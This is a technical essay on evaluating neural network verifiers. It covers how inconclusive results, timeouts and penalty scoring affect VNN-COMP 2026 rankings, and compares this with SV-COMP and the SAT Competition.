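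In a trial on the training images, an ordinary binary search averaged 12.7 queries and 10,162 CPU seconds per pair. Running two queries at a time shortened the average wait from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised the computation to 12,750 CPU seconds per pair, or about 170 CPU-days for the 1,147 training pairs. A suite with one fixed radius would have needed 1,147 queries instead of about 13,500.

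This work gives the share of images that are robust at each radius on the grid. The ranking of two networks can change with the radius, just as it did for P and Q. At radius 0.012, the network called "net" was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. A study that used only 0.012, a common choice, would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order for readers concerned with changes of 0.04.

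The curves leave out misclassified images, so a network with poor accuracy can still have a good curve. Including them makes little difference here, because "net" classified 99 of the 100 training images correctly and relu_4_1024 classified 93 correctly. Out of all 100 images, roughly 49 were robust at a radius of 0.04 for "net" and roughly 61 for relu_4_1024.

Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. The test did not reject this for 11 of the 12 networks. They found no significant difference between training and test images. For five networks, they checked a further 400 images and again found no significant difference. They suggest that a modest sample may therefore be enough to describe a network's robustness. This seems plausible for these networks, although a test on 100 images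 detects only fairly large departures from a log-normal shape. Most of the adversarially trained networks they examined later did not fit a log-normal distribution.

Another finding supports OVAL21's decision to set the radius separately for each network. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii on the same test images averaged only 0.39, and was 0.13 for the least similar pair. A radius close to an image's critical radius on one network may therefore be far from that image's critical radius on another.

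### When the critical radius is only bracketed

Timeouts and memory failures can leave some radii undecided. Suppose the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009. Bosman and colleagues then record 0.003 as a conservative lower bound and 0.009 as an upper bound, and call the difference, 0.006, the verification gap. Without timeouts the gap would be one grid step, 0.002. Plotting one curve from the lower bounds and another from the upper bounds shows the uncertainty, because the true curve must lie between them.

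Only 61 of the 2,301 pairs (2.6%) had such a hole. The results were much worse for adversarially trained, convolutional and CIFAR-10 networks, even though Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN on graphics processors for most of these. The table gives some of their figures for test images. The grid step is 0.002 for MNIST and 0.0039 for the other datasets.

| Network | Training | Hole in the search | No query decided | Average gap |
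|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (nn) | Standard | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected (nn) | PGD | 35% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convMedG) | PGD at 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected (GTSRB_7_1024) | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected (CIFAR_7_1024) | Standard | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected (CIFAR_7_1024) | PGD | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |

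With gaps this wide, the lower bounds depend on the verifier as much as on the network. A network can look fragile because the verifier stops early without a result. This is a particular risk when comparing training methods, since adversarial training generally made these networks harder to verify. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis for this reason.

The average gaps also leave out images for which the verifier decided no query, so for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the average of 0.023 covers only 38% of the images. The remaining images could be included by giving each a bracket from 0 to the largest radius tried, but the two curves would then be visibly too far apart to serve as a measurement.

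### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Queries per image | Good for | Bad for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed radius | 1 | Finding the share of images that are robust at a radius the application justifies | Separating tools, if most critical radii are far from it |
| A radius for each image, as in OVAL21 | 1, after two searches to set it | Comparing tools on hard queries | Estimating or comparing the robustness of networks |
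| Many radii for each image | 5 in the traffic-sign suite, about 12 with binary search | Comparing networks when nobody knows the right radius | Networks so hard to verify that the brackets stay wide |

A fixed radius is the right choice for someone who knows how much their camera's pixels can vary, because they don't need results at other radii. Most suites have no such justification for their radius, so a range of radii is safer for them. VNN-COMP can't easily run a binary search over radii, because it gives tools a fixed list of files and each step of the search depends on the previous answer. It can include a preset grid of radii, as the traffic-sign suite does, but with a six-hour cap, each extra radius leaves room for fewer images.

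Testing each image at several radii would also reveal more about the tools than a total does. On an image with a critical radius of 0.05, P would prove robustness up to 0.045 and find counterexamples from 0.1, while Q would prove robustness only up to 0.02 but find counterexamples from 0.055. These results would show that P has the better bounds and Q the better falsifier. A user who ran both tools would narrow the critical radius to between 0.045 and 0.055, a much smaller range than either tool gives alone.

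## How should inconclusive results be counted and reported?

On the 2026 suite Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 queries, found counterexamples to 11 and left 22 undecided. Ladner and colleagues list its score as 100.0, because no other tool earned more points. Readers who see only that score can't tell that the tool left more than a third of the queries undecided, why it failed on them, or how much those queries could change the assessment of the networks.

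### Six ways to end without an answer

| Outcome | About the tool | About the network |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Its method is too slow for this query and limit | Perhaps a small margin, but the property may be true or false |
| Out of memory | Its search tree or matrices outgrew the machine | Usually only that the network is large |
| Crash | It has a bug | Nothing |
| Unsupported operation | Its developers have not implemented some layer or function | Only that the network contains it |
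| "Unknown" from an incomplete method | Its bounds are too loose here, and more time won't help | The smallest margin is no larger than the error in the bounds |
| Counterexample that fails on replay | It has a rounding problem or a bug in its output | Some allowed input may have a margin close to 0 |

VNN-COMP gives 0 points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown", and its results tables don't separate the three. The tables also omit any tool that timed out on every query in a suite. The table for the vision transformers lists six of the 13 tools, so readers can't tell whether the other seven timed out on all 200 queries or never attempted them.

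"Unknown" is sometimes the only correct answer. When a robustness query has several possible violations, one for each wrong class, Troxell and colleagues point out that a verifier should return "unknown" if it has found no violation but could not rule them all out. If a tool rules out eight of nine wrong classes but cannot resolve the ninth, its developers could still report the eight.

A counterexample that fails on replay can still show that the network is close to a violation. If the replayed margin is 0.0003, for example, the smallest margin in the ball is at most 0.0003. Some failures have other causes. Agate has 661 wrong results on safeNLP, where other tools found valid counterexamples to 662 queries, which fits the developer's account of a bug in writing out counterexamples. The competition counts these results as errors, but for someone studying the network they are undecided queries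 that another tool could settle.

The best data on how often each kind occurs come from NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the suite of 912 C programs on which Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers. Of the 7,296 runs, 6,278 were inconclusive. More than half of these ended close to the 900-second limit, and almost a third in the first few seconds. Almost all the wrong answers also came in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly over the time allowed.

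The tools' own labels give a different breakdown: 43% timeouts, 17% memory failures, 22% "unknown" and 18% errors. This is partly because CBMC, one of the eight tools, returns an error code when it runs out of time. Even if all 340 of its errors were timeouts, the timeout share would rise only to 48%, so some runs with other labels must also have ended late. It is therefore worth recording when each run stopped as well as its label.

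The log files record the reasons for many of the early exits. The tool 2LS answered "unknown" on 894 queries, and its log shows a check that rejects programs containing functions such as cos or exp. CPAChecker stopped at a standard C function for filling memory, and its message named the setting that would have enabled that function. A longer time limit would not have helped in either case. UAutomizer sometimes gave a true "unknown", reporting that it could not complete a proof because it only approximates tanh.

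Counting unsupported queries separately can change a ranking. On VeriStress-GT, α,β-CROWN proved 86% of the queries and NeuralSAT 84%. But NeuralSAT had an error or lacked support on 12 of the 225, and it proved 88% of the rest. The 84% is more useful to someone who has this mix of networks, and the 88% to someone who knows that the tool can load theirs. A fair comparison of the two methods would instead use only the queries that both tools support, because the 12 queries may be harder or easier than the rest.

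### Bounds on the share of robust inputs

Suppose a verifier runs on a set of images at one radius. Let v be the share it proves robust, r the share with a valid counterexample (including images the network already misclassifies), and u the undecided share. Each undecided image is either robust or not, so

v ≤ true share of robust images ≤ v + u

The upper end also equals 1 − r, so it depends only on the counterexamples, while the lower end depends only on the proofs.

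Take 1,000 images, of which a tool proves 620, refutes 230 and leaves 150 undecided. Between 62% and 77% of them are robust. If the images are a random sample from a larger population, each end also has a sampling error. With a share s at that end and n images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The margin of sampling error is 3.0 percentage points at the lower end and 2.6 at the upper, which widens the range to about 59% to 80%. With 10,000 images and the same shares, the range would be about 61% to 78%. Ten times as many images would help very little because 15 points of the width come from undecided queries, which more images would not reduce.

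Running a falsifier on the 150 undecided images takes much less computation. If PGD finds counterexamples for 90 of them, r rises to 32% and the range for these 1,000 images shrinks to 62–68%. The lower end stays at 62% because only a better proof method can raise it. For ResNet-4B at a radius of 2/255, plain CROWN proved 0.2% of images robust and PGD found no counterexample for 61.4%, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere between those two figures.

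The bound holds only if the proofs are sound and the counterexamples valid, and it covers only the queries in the set. For Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN's results give a range of 45% to 82%, but Kaulen deliberately chose many slow queries for that suite. Of the 60,000 queries he drew them from, 5% timed out, so the range for the original test images would be only five points wide. The same calculation applies to any study with many undecided queries, such as RnnVerify's, which had 931.

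### Undecided queries differ from decided ones

Dropping the 150 undecided images from the first run would give 620/850, or 73% robust. That number is a good estimate only if the undecided images are robust about as often as the decided ones. The 2026 competition results allow a test of this assumption, because some tools decided queries that others left open:

| Suite and tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Share that holds, undecided dropped | Share that holds, from other tools |
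|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component lifetimes (Collins), CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 | 100% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, n2v | 0 | 32 | 168 | 0% | 63.5% to 83.5% |

Eight other tools found counterexamples to all 17 queries that CORA left undecided. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 queries, while n2v proved none. In both cases, dropping the undecided queries gives a badly wrong answer, but the range from v to v + u includes the correct one (72.6% to 100% for CORA, 0% to 84% for n2v).

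Tools don't fail at random. A tool with weak falsification leaves sat queries open, and one with weak bounds leaves unsat queries open. Queries close to the critical radius are hard for both. Troxell and colleagues' experiments with polynomial networks show the effect of distance from the boundary. They placed each ball a set distance from a known point where the margin is zero. α,β-CROWN proved five out of five queries at a distance of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001.

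Counting every undecided query as a violation gives v, which researchers often report as certified or verified accuracy. This is a legitimate guarantee, but it makes a network look fragile if the verifier can't handle that network. Counting undecided queries as robust gives v + u. Troxell and colleagues describe VNN-COMP as treating a query as robust whenever no tool finds a counterexample. In the scoring, this affects only tools that answered unsat, since a timeout scores zero either way. If the same rule were used to judge networks, it would count a lack of good attacks as evidence of robustness.

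### When guessing pays

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for an inconclusive one and −150 for a wrong one. Suppose a tool has run out of time on a query, and the probability that the property holds is p. If every error is caught, answering unsat earns on average

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer.

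The penalty for a wrong answer is large enough to decide rankings. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 right answers and one wrong one, and scored 440 points. Vibecheck gave 53 right answers and no wrong ones, and won the suite with 530 points.

But the organisers catch a false unsat only if some entrant submits a valid counterexample. Let d be the probability of that when the answer is wrong. An uncaught error earns 10 points like a correct answer, so a guess is worth 10 points minus 160 for each caught error:

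10 − 160d(1 − p)

Guessing then pays when p is above 1 − 1/(16d).

| Chance that an error is caught (d) | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.75% |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 6.25% or less | any |

Errors are least likely to be caught on queries where every falsifier does badly, so a tool like SobolBox can collect points for undetected errors there. Queries with planted counterexamples would raise d to 100% if the organisers scored them against the known answers.

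The incentives are much better for sat answers, because the organisers replay every counterexample. NeuralSAT had 963 right answers on safeNLP and 86 wrong ones, which made 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points and a score of 0. SobolBox had only 203 right answers but none wrong, and scored 18.8. NeuralSAT's valid counterexamples and wrong results add up to 659, close to the 662 queries known to be sat, so most of the errors were probably counterexamples that failed on replay. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" to those 86 queries, it would have scored 89.2 on the suite. Its total would have risen from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6, moving it from fourth place to third. Replaying a counterexample takes one run of the network, so developers have a strong reason to build this check into their tools.

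### Scaling every suite to 100

A tool's score on a suite is 100 times its points divided by the best tool's points. The final ranking adds these scores, so all 24 regular suites have equal weight. Without this scaling, safeNLP, with 1,080 queries, would count 60 times as much as VGG-16, which has 18. After scaling, a single query is worth about 0.09 points on safeNLP and 5.6 on VGG-16.

The scaling hides how much of a suite is unsolved, as with the score of 100.0 for solving 38 of 60 queries. It also makes each score depend on the other entrants. On the vision transformers, ACT has 200 unsat answers and α,β-CROWN has 123, so α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 but would have scored 100 without ACT. ACT's result is surprising, since it proved only 35 queries on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. No entrant found a counterexample to any of ACT's 200 answers, but if some of them are false, every other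 tool's score on the suite is too low.

A negative total on a suite becomes 0 in the results tables, so a tool that would otherwise score 0 there loses nothing by guessing. In 2026 no entrant found a valid counterexample on four of the regular suites (NN4Sys, VGG-16, the vision transformers and YOLO), so the program that always prints "unsat" would have scored 100 on each. On LinearizeNN it would have been right 59 times and wrong once, for a score of 73. On nearly all the other suites, the penalties for its errors would have left it with 0. Its total would have been about 475, more than SobolBox's 450.8 and slightly less than nnenum's 489.3.

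Including negative scores in the total would remove this loophole. The program's 662 wrong answers on safeNLP alone would lower its total by almost 900 points.

### How other competitions treat "unknown"

SV-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers of ordinary software, uses nearly the same ratio of penalty to reward. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, while a correct report of a violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16 (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). All other outcomes earn 0. In both cases, a guess raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct exceeds 32/34, or 94.1%.

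SV-COMP and VNN-COMP differ mainly in how the organisers detect errors. Each SV-COMP task comes with an expected result, so a false proof is usually caught even if no other tool finds the violation. In many categories the verifier must also supply a witness, a file with evidence for its answer, which a separate program must confirm. Without that confirmation, a correct answer earns 0 points, the same as "unknown". VNN-COMP is stricter with counterexamples, deducting 150 points for one that fails on replay unless it misses narrowly, but more lenient with proofs, for which it requires no evidence.

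SV-COMP also combines its categories differently. It divides a tool's points by the number of tasks in the category, regardless of the other entrants' results. A tool that solves half of a category therefore gets about half of the available credit, even if it is the best. One of the overall rankings counts only proofs and another counts only violations. Such rankings would be useful in VNN-COMP too, given how different the tools' strengths are.

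The SAT Competition, for programs that solve logical formulas, is stricter still. Recent editions rank solvers by PAR-2, an average running time that counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit, so a quick "unknown" scores the same as a timeout. A wrong answer disqualifies the solver, and in the main track an unsat answer needs a proof that a second program can check, so guessing is never worthwhile.

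### Explaining the timeouts

Knowing that a query timed out doesn't tell a developer what to improve. Troxell and colleagues propose a Difficulty Profile, a set of five measures that anyone can compute for a robustness query without running a verifier:

- **Smallest sampled margin.** The lowest margin found on a sample of allowed inputs, some of them drawn near the edge of the ball.
- **Relative interval gap.** The smallest sampled margin minus the interval bound, divided by the size of the smallest sampled margin.
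- **Unstable fraction.** The share of hidden units whose input can take either sign according to interval bounds.
- **Local complexity.** The logarithm of the number of different gradients of the margin at the sampled points, after rounding.
- **Effective dimension.** The number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive. For a gradient g it is (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ², averaged over the sample. A gradient of (3, 0, 0) gives 1 and (1, 1, 1) gives 3.

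For the small network 1 − |x|, both hidden units are unstable at every radius, the gradient takes two values, and the effective dimension is 1. Only the margin and the gap change with the radius:

| Radius ε | Smallest margin | Interval bound | Relative interval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 99 |

Troxell and colleagues applied the profile to two older VNN-COMP suites. On the fully connected MNIST suite, the last 16 of 90 queries have relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. They conclude that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. On OVAL21, seven queries could each be proved by at most two of the five verifiers. All seven have an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on the MNIST suite. They suggest that these queries are hard because sensitivity is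 spread over so many inputs.

Both explanations are plausible, but the measures don't rule out others. The relative gap grows when the bounds are loose and also when the margin is small, so it should be read together with the margin. For the small network at a radius of 0.99, the gap is 99, although one split settles the query. The effective dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for the CIFAR-10 images of OVAL21, so part of the difference between the suites comes from image size.

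The profile is more convincing on networks built to isolate one difficulty. In one VeriStress-GT construction, the local complexity is 0 and the effective dimension is close to 0, yet verifiers slow down or time out as the interval gap grows. Across all the suites, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small, so counting unstable units, a common measure of difficulty, would be a poor way to predict timeouts on those queries. Troxell and colleagues also tried 22 other measures and left them out, typically because they predicted running time or timeouts poorly. If they chose the remaining five using the same queries, those five will look somewhat better there than on new ones.

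The profile could also help with undecided queries. If they have much smaller margins or larger gaps than the decided queries in a study, that is direct evidence against dropping them.

### An example of a results table

The table below shows invented results for the earlier example of 1,000 randomly drawn images. Tool A uses branch-and-bound and now includes the PGD search. Tool B runs a stronger attack and a single pass of bound propagation. Both tools had 100 seconds and 16 GB of memory per query.

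| | Tool A | Tool B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsat | 620 | 480 | 628 |
| Sat, counterexample replayed | 320 | 335 | 338 |
| Timeout | 38 | 5 | |
| Out of memory | 12 | 0 | |
| Crash | 3 | 0 | |
| Unsupported operation | 0 | 0 | |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 180 | |
| Counterexample failed on replay | 7 | 0 | |
| **All undecided** | **60** | **185** | **34** |
| Robust share of these images | 62.0–68.0% | 48.0–66.5% | 62.8–66.2% |
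| Robust share with sampling error | 59.0–70.9% | 44.9–69.4% | 59.8–69.1% |

The last column has no breakdown by cause because the two tools can fail on the same image for different reasons. B decides 26 of the 60 images that A left undecided, 18 of them by finding a counterexample, so A's developers should probably improve their attack before asking for a longer time limit. B returned "unknown" for most of the images it left undecided, and more time would not change those results.

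## What do runtime figures say when some queries time out?

A timeout at 100 seconds shows only that the tool needed more than 100 seconds. It might have finished at 101 seconds or after a year. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

Suppose tool A solves 8 of 10 queries in 1 second each and reaches a 100-second limit on the other two. Tool B solves all 10 in 30 seconds each. Which tool is faster depends on what one assumes about A's two missing times, and the usual averages rely on an unstated assumption about them.

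### Three misleading averages

Averaging only the solved queries gives 1 second for A and 30 for B, but it ignores the queries A failed to solve. The average can also rise when a verifier improves. If a new version of A also solves a ninth query, in 91 seconds, A's average goes from 1 second to 11.

Another common choice is to compare the tools only on queries that both solve. Here that again gives 1 second against 30. This comparison uses the same queries for both tools, but it leaves out the two on which B did better. The shared queries are also the ones that are easy for the weaker tool. The running times that Ladner and colleagues list for individual queries show how strong this effect can be. Of the first 45 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 results, Agate proved three and nnenum proved all of them. Nnenum averaged about 11 seconds on the 45 but only 1.4 seconds on the three that Agate also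 proved.

The third shortcut records each timed-out query as taking exactly the time limit. A's average is then (8 × 1 + 2 × 100)/10 = 20.8 seconds, which looks better than B's 30. But 20.8 is only a lower bound on A's true average, while B's 30 is exact. If A would need more than 146 seconds for each of the two hard queries, B is faster on average.

The median is safer. A solved more than half of the queries, so its median is 1 second no matter how long the other two would have taken. But the median gives no information about those two queries, which may be the ones a user cares about most.

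### Putting a price on a timeout

PAR-k, the penalised average runtime, counts each unsolved query as k times the time limit L:

PAR-k = (total time on solved queries + k × L × number of unsolved queries) / number of queries

With k = 2 and a 100-second limit, A's figure is (8 + 2 × 200)/10 = 40.8, so B leads. Changing either the limit or k can reverse the order:

| Limit (seconds) | k | A | B | Leader |
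|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 8.8 | 40 | A |
| 50 | 2 | 20.8 | 30 | A |
| 50 | 10 | 100.8 | 30 | B |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 | 30 | A |
| 100 | 2 | 40.8 | 30 | B |
| 100 | 10 | 200.8 | 30 | B |

At a limit of 20 seconds, B solves nothing. Each tool solves the same queries in the same times at all the longer limits, so the ranking there depends only on the product k × L. A leads when the product is below 146, and B leads when it is above.

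PAR-2 equals the true average if the unsolved queries would have taken twice the limit on average. There is rarely evidence for that, and branch-and-bound's running time can grow so steeply that the real figure may be far higher. The penalty k × L is better thought of as the number of seconds of computing the user would give up to avoid one undecided query. Someone certifying an aircraft component would presumably set it much higher than someone screening thousands of candidate networks. A paper that reports PAR-2 should therefore also give the number of timeouts and check whether another k changes the ranking. A study that times a new method against unrolling needs the same check if either method times out.

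PAR-k also gives a quick "unknown" the full penalty, although the user loses hardly any time. This matters when there are many queries to get through. Tool A takes 208 seconds over the ten queries and answers eight, or about 38 answers per 1,000 seconds. If it gave up on each query after 5 seconds, it would need 18 seconds for the same eight answers, or about 444 per 1,000 seconds. Brix and colleagues point out that because VNN-COMP limits the time for each query separately, the optimal strategy is to keep trying until the limit. They suggest a single time limit for the whole suite, which would reward tools that give up early on queries they can't solve.

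### Cactus plots and survival curves

A cactus plot shows runtimes without assigning a penalty to timeouts. For each tool, the times of its solved queries are sorted from shortest to longest, and the nth time is plotted at position n. A's curve is flat at 1 second and stops at n = 8, and B's is flat at 30 seconds and stops at n = 10. A curve extends further right if the tool solved more queries and sits lower if it solved them faster. The points below a horizontal line at a shorter time limit represent the queries each tool would have solved under that limit, provided the tool doesn't adapt its strategy to the limit.

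The queries are ordered separately for each tool, so the nth query on one curve may not be the nth on another. Two tools could have identical curves without solving any of the same queries. The plot therefore can't show whether running both would help.

A plot that combines several suites gives the most weight to the largest suite. Ladner and colleagues include cactus plots both for all queries together and for each suite. SafeNLP makes up 32% of the regular track's queries but counts for only one twenty-fourth of the ranking.

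A survival curve, which medical researchers use for censored data, shows the estimated share of queries still unsolved after a given time. It is useful when queries have different time limits. If every query has the same limit and every failure is a timeout, the curve contains the same information as a cactus plot.

Suppose a tool runs three queries with a limit of 20 seconds and three with a limit of 100. It solves two of the first group, after 5 and 10 seconds, and two of the second, after 15 and 60 seconds. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the unsolved share by 1 − 1/r at each solution, where r is the number of queries still running just before it. After 15 seconds the unsolved share is

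5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 1/2

One query reaches its time limit at 20 seconds, which leaves two running. One of these is solved at 60 seconds, which halves the estimated unsolved share to 1/4, so the tool solves an estimated 75% of such queries within a minute. The raw count, four out of six, gives 67% because it treats the query that stopped at 20 seconds as if it were still unsolved at 60.

The method assumes that queries with short time limits are otherwise like the rest, but proposers often give harder networks longer limits. A memory failure after 40 seconds is also not equivalent to a timeout at 40 seconds, because the tool needed more memory, and more time would not have helped. More time would not have helped a tool that returns "unknown" because it has no other method to try, either.

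### Same price, different machines

Running times also depend on the computer. In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, teams ran their own tools on machines with between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues concluded that the differences made the results incomparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run everything on rented Amazon machines of roughly equal price, about three dollars an hour in 2022. These were the options in 2026:

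| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |

Equal price is a reasonable standard for someone who rents computers. It measures what each tool achieves for the money, so a change in cloud prices could change which comparison counts as fair. It doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because each team picks the machine that suits its own tool.

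The available machines can also be a poor fit for some verifier designs. ERAN, a 2021 entrant, needed both a strong GPU and strong CPUs. Its developers reported in Bak and colleagues that one type of processor had held up the other on the machine they used.

In 2026 the top eight tools all ran on the machine with the A10G graphics processor, but tools have ranked highly without one. Brix and colleagues report that in 2024 the tools in second to fifth place (PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV) all ran without a graphics processor. NNV has since moved to the A10G machine, although its developers say that only one of its methods uses the graphics processor.

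The rental price doesn't include software licences. Several tools use Gurobi for some of their work, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB. PyRAT is closed source, though academics can get a free licence for research. According to the developers' descriptions, n2v, in eighth place, was the highest-ranked tool in 2026 that is fully open-source and needs no commercial software. A user without a Gurobi licence can still run α,β-CROWN, which needs one only for certain suites, but probably won't match the published times on those suites.

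### Start-up time

VNN-COMP restarts the tool for every query, so each runtime includes the time to load libraries and get access to a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues report that start-up times in 2025 ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. The organisers measure each tool's shortest run on trivial networks and adjust its time limits accordingly. Without this adjustment, NNV would have had less than 6 seconds for verification on safeNLP, where the limit is 20 seconds.

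The correction can be too small when a tool's startup time varies. In 2021, some tools could run with or without a graphics processor and started more slowly with one. Suppose such a tool starts in 1 second without it and 5 seconds with it. The correction, taken from the shortest run, is 1 second, so every run on the graphics processor looks 4 seconds slower than it should. Bak and colleagues acknowledged this unintended penalty and published a second set of scores with a separate correction for each mode. Whether ERAN or OVAL took third place depended partly on which correction was applied.

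Whether to subtract start-up time depends on how many queries the user runs. On one ACAS Xu query in 2026, PyRAT took 1.11 seconds and nnenum 1.12. These times must already exclude start-up, which takes PyRAT 7.5 seconds. Someone who launches each tool for that one query would wait about 8.6 seconds for PyRAT and 2.0 for nnenum, but someone who checks thousands of properties of the same network could keep the tool loaded and would find the two equally fast. Brix and colleagues consider the second case more typical and propose giving tools a batch of queries at once.

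Published times also exclude the time developers spend choosing settings. NNV's developers tailor their method to each suite, and PyRAT's developers choose among several modes. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning. If so, a newcomer can expect to reproduce NeuralSAT's times on a similar problem more easily than those of a hand-tuned tool.

### Why the time bonus disappeared

Early competitions gave extra points for speed. In 2021 the fastest tool on each solved query received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. Times below 1 second counted as 1 second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal. *vnncomp2021 results*, the online repository for that year's scores, gives the example of a query that nnenum solved in 6.4 seconds after the start-up correction and Venus2 in 10.5. Nnenum got 12 points, Venus2 got 11, and the remaining tools got 10 each.

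These bonuses could make up for some unsolved queries. A tool that was fastest on 84 queries earned 1,008 points, more than a tool that solved 100 queries but was never one of the two fastest. If a simple attack could find a counterexample, a correct answer was worth only 1 point, so the fastest tool earned twice as much for its speed as for being correct.

VNN-COMP dropped the bonus in 2023, although the 2024 and 2025 reports wrongly suggest a later date by saying that there was no bonus "as opposed to previous years". The rules in the reports since 2024 don't explain the decision, but noise in the start-up correction is a likely reason. Brix and colleagues called the measurement flawed and noted that start-up can take up most of the total time on easy queries.

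In the 2026 results, ACT took 1.02 seconds on the ACAS Xu query just mentioned, and α,β-CROWN took 1.51. Under the old rules, ACT, PyRAT and nnenum would have tied for first place, and α,β-CROWN would have missed the top bonus. But ACT's time excludes an estimated 10.9 seconds of start-up, and a 5% error in that estimate would be larger than the gap between ACT and α,β-CROWN.

### The 2026 ranking

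Without a bonus, a correct answer earns the same whether it takes one second or the whole time limit. The final scores for the regular track, out of a possible 2,400, were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved (of 3,373) | Start-up (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 5.6 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1.7 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 7.5 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 3.2 |
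| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 8.2 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1.0 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 2.9 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 4.1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 3.6 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10.9 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 0.9 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 7.4 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 2.7 |

A tool's speed affects these scores only when it exceeds the time limit. On the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each and SobolBox between 64 and 70. Both earned full points on all 45 because the limit is 116 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, SobolBox would have earned nothing on them. Vibecheck, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries and scored 100.0, although Vibecheck took more than 3 seconds on each of those first 45.

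The individual runtimes do show how much faster verification has become. The 45 queries probably test the clear-of-conflict property on each of the 45 networks, since that property comes first in the original list and all the answers are unsat. PyRAT's runtimes are several thousand times shorter than Reluplex's average of 2.7 hours, though part of the gain comes from newer and larger machines.

The gap of 65.4 points between first and second place depends heavily on the traffic sign suite, which has only nine images. On that suite, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, which gave α,β-CROWN a lead of 38.9 points.

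The order further down the table reflects how many suites a tool supports. Bright has results on 11 suites and NNV on 19. Bright scored higher than NNV on ten of its 11 and tied on the other, yet it finished two places lower. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours tools that support every suite and defend this as an incentive to handle new problems. Someone with a plain ReLU network in one of the formats Bright supports should probably use the results on the relevant suites instead of the overall order.

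### Running several tools

A ranking suggests that a user should install the winner and ignore the rest. König's study of 79 networks, in which no verifier dominated, is the best evidence against that. Five of its eight verifiers ran on ordinary processors. The results for the other three, which used graphics processors, show how much a user could gain by combining tools:

| Strategy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Total (of 5,000) |
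|---|---|---|---|
| MN-BaB alone | 2,103 | 1,639 | 3,742 |
| BaDNB alone | 1,188 | 2,332 | 3,520 |
| α,β-CROWN alone | 2,247 | 1,828 | 4,075 |
| The best tool for each dataset | 2,247 | 2,332 | 4,579 |
| All three, keeping any answer | 2,308 | 2,364 | 4,672 |

Running all three tools solves 597 more queries than running α,β-CROWN alone, an increase of 15%. Using only α,β-CROWN on MNIST and only BaDNB on CIFAR-10 achieves most of that gain, solving 504 more.

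The number of queries each tool solves is a poor guide to which tools to combine. BaDNB solves the fewest, but at least 504 of them are queries that α,β-CROWN doesn't solve. MN-BaB solves the second most, but it can add at most 93 to what those two solve together. A tool that ranks last may therefore still be one that users of the top-ranked tool need. A results table could show each tool's contribution by listing the queries that no other tool solved.

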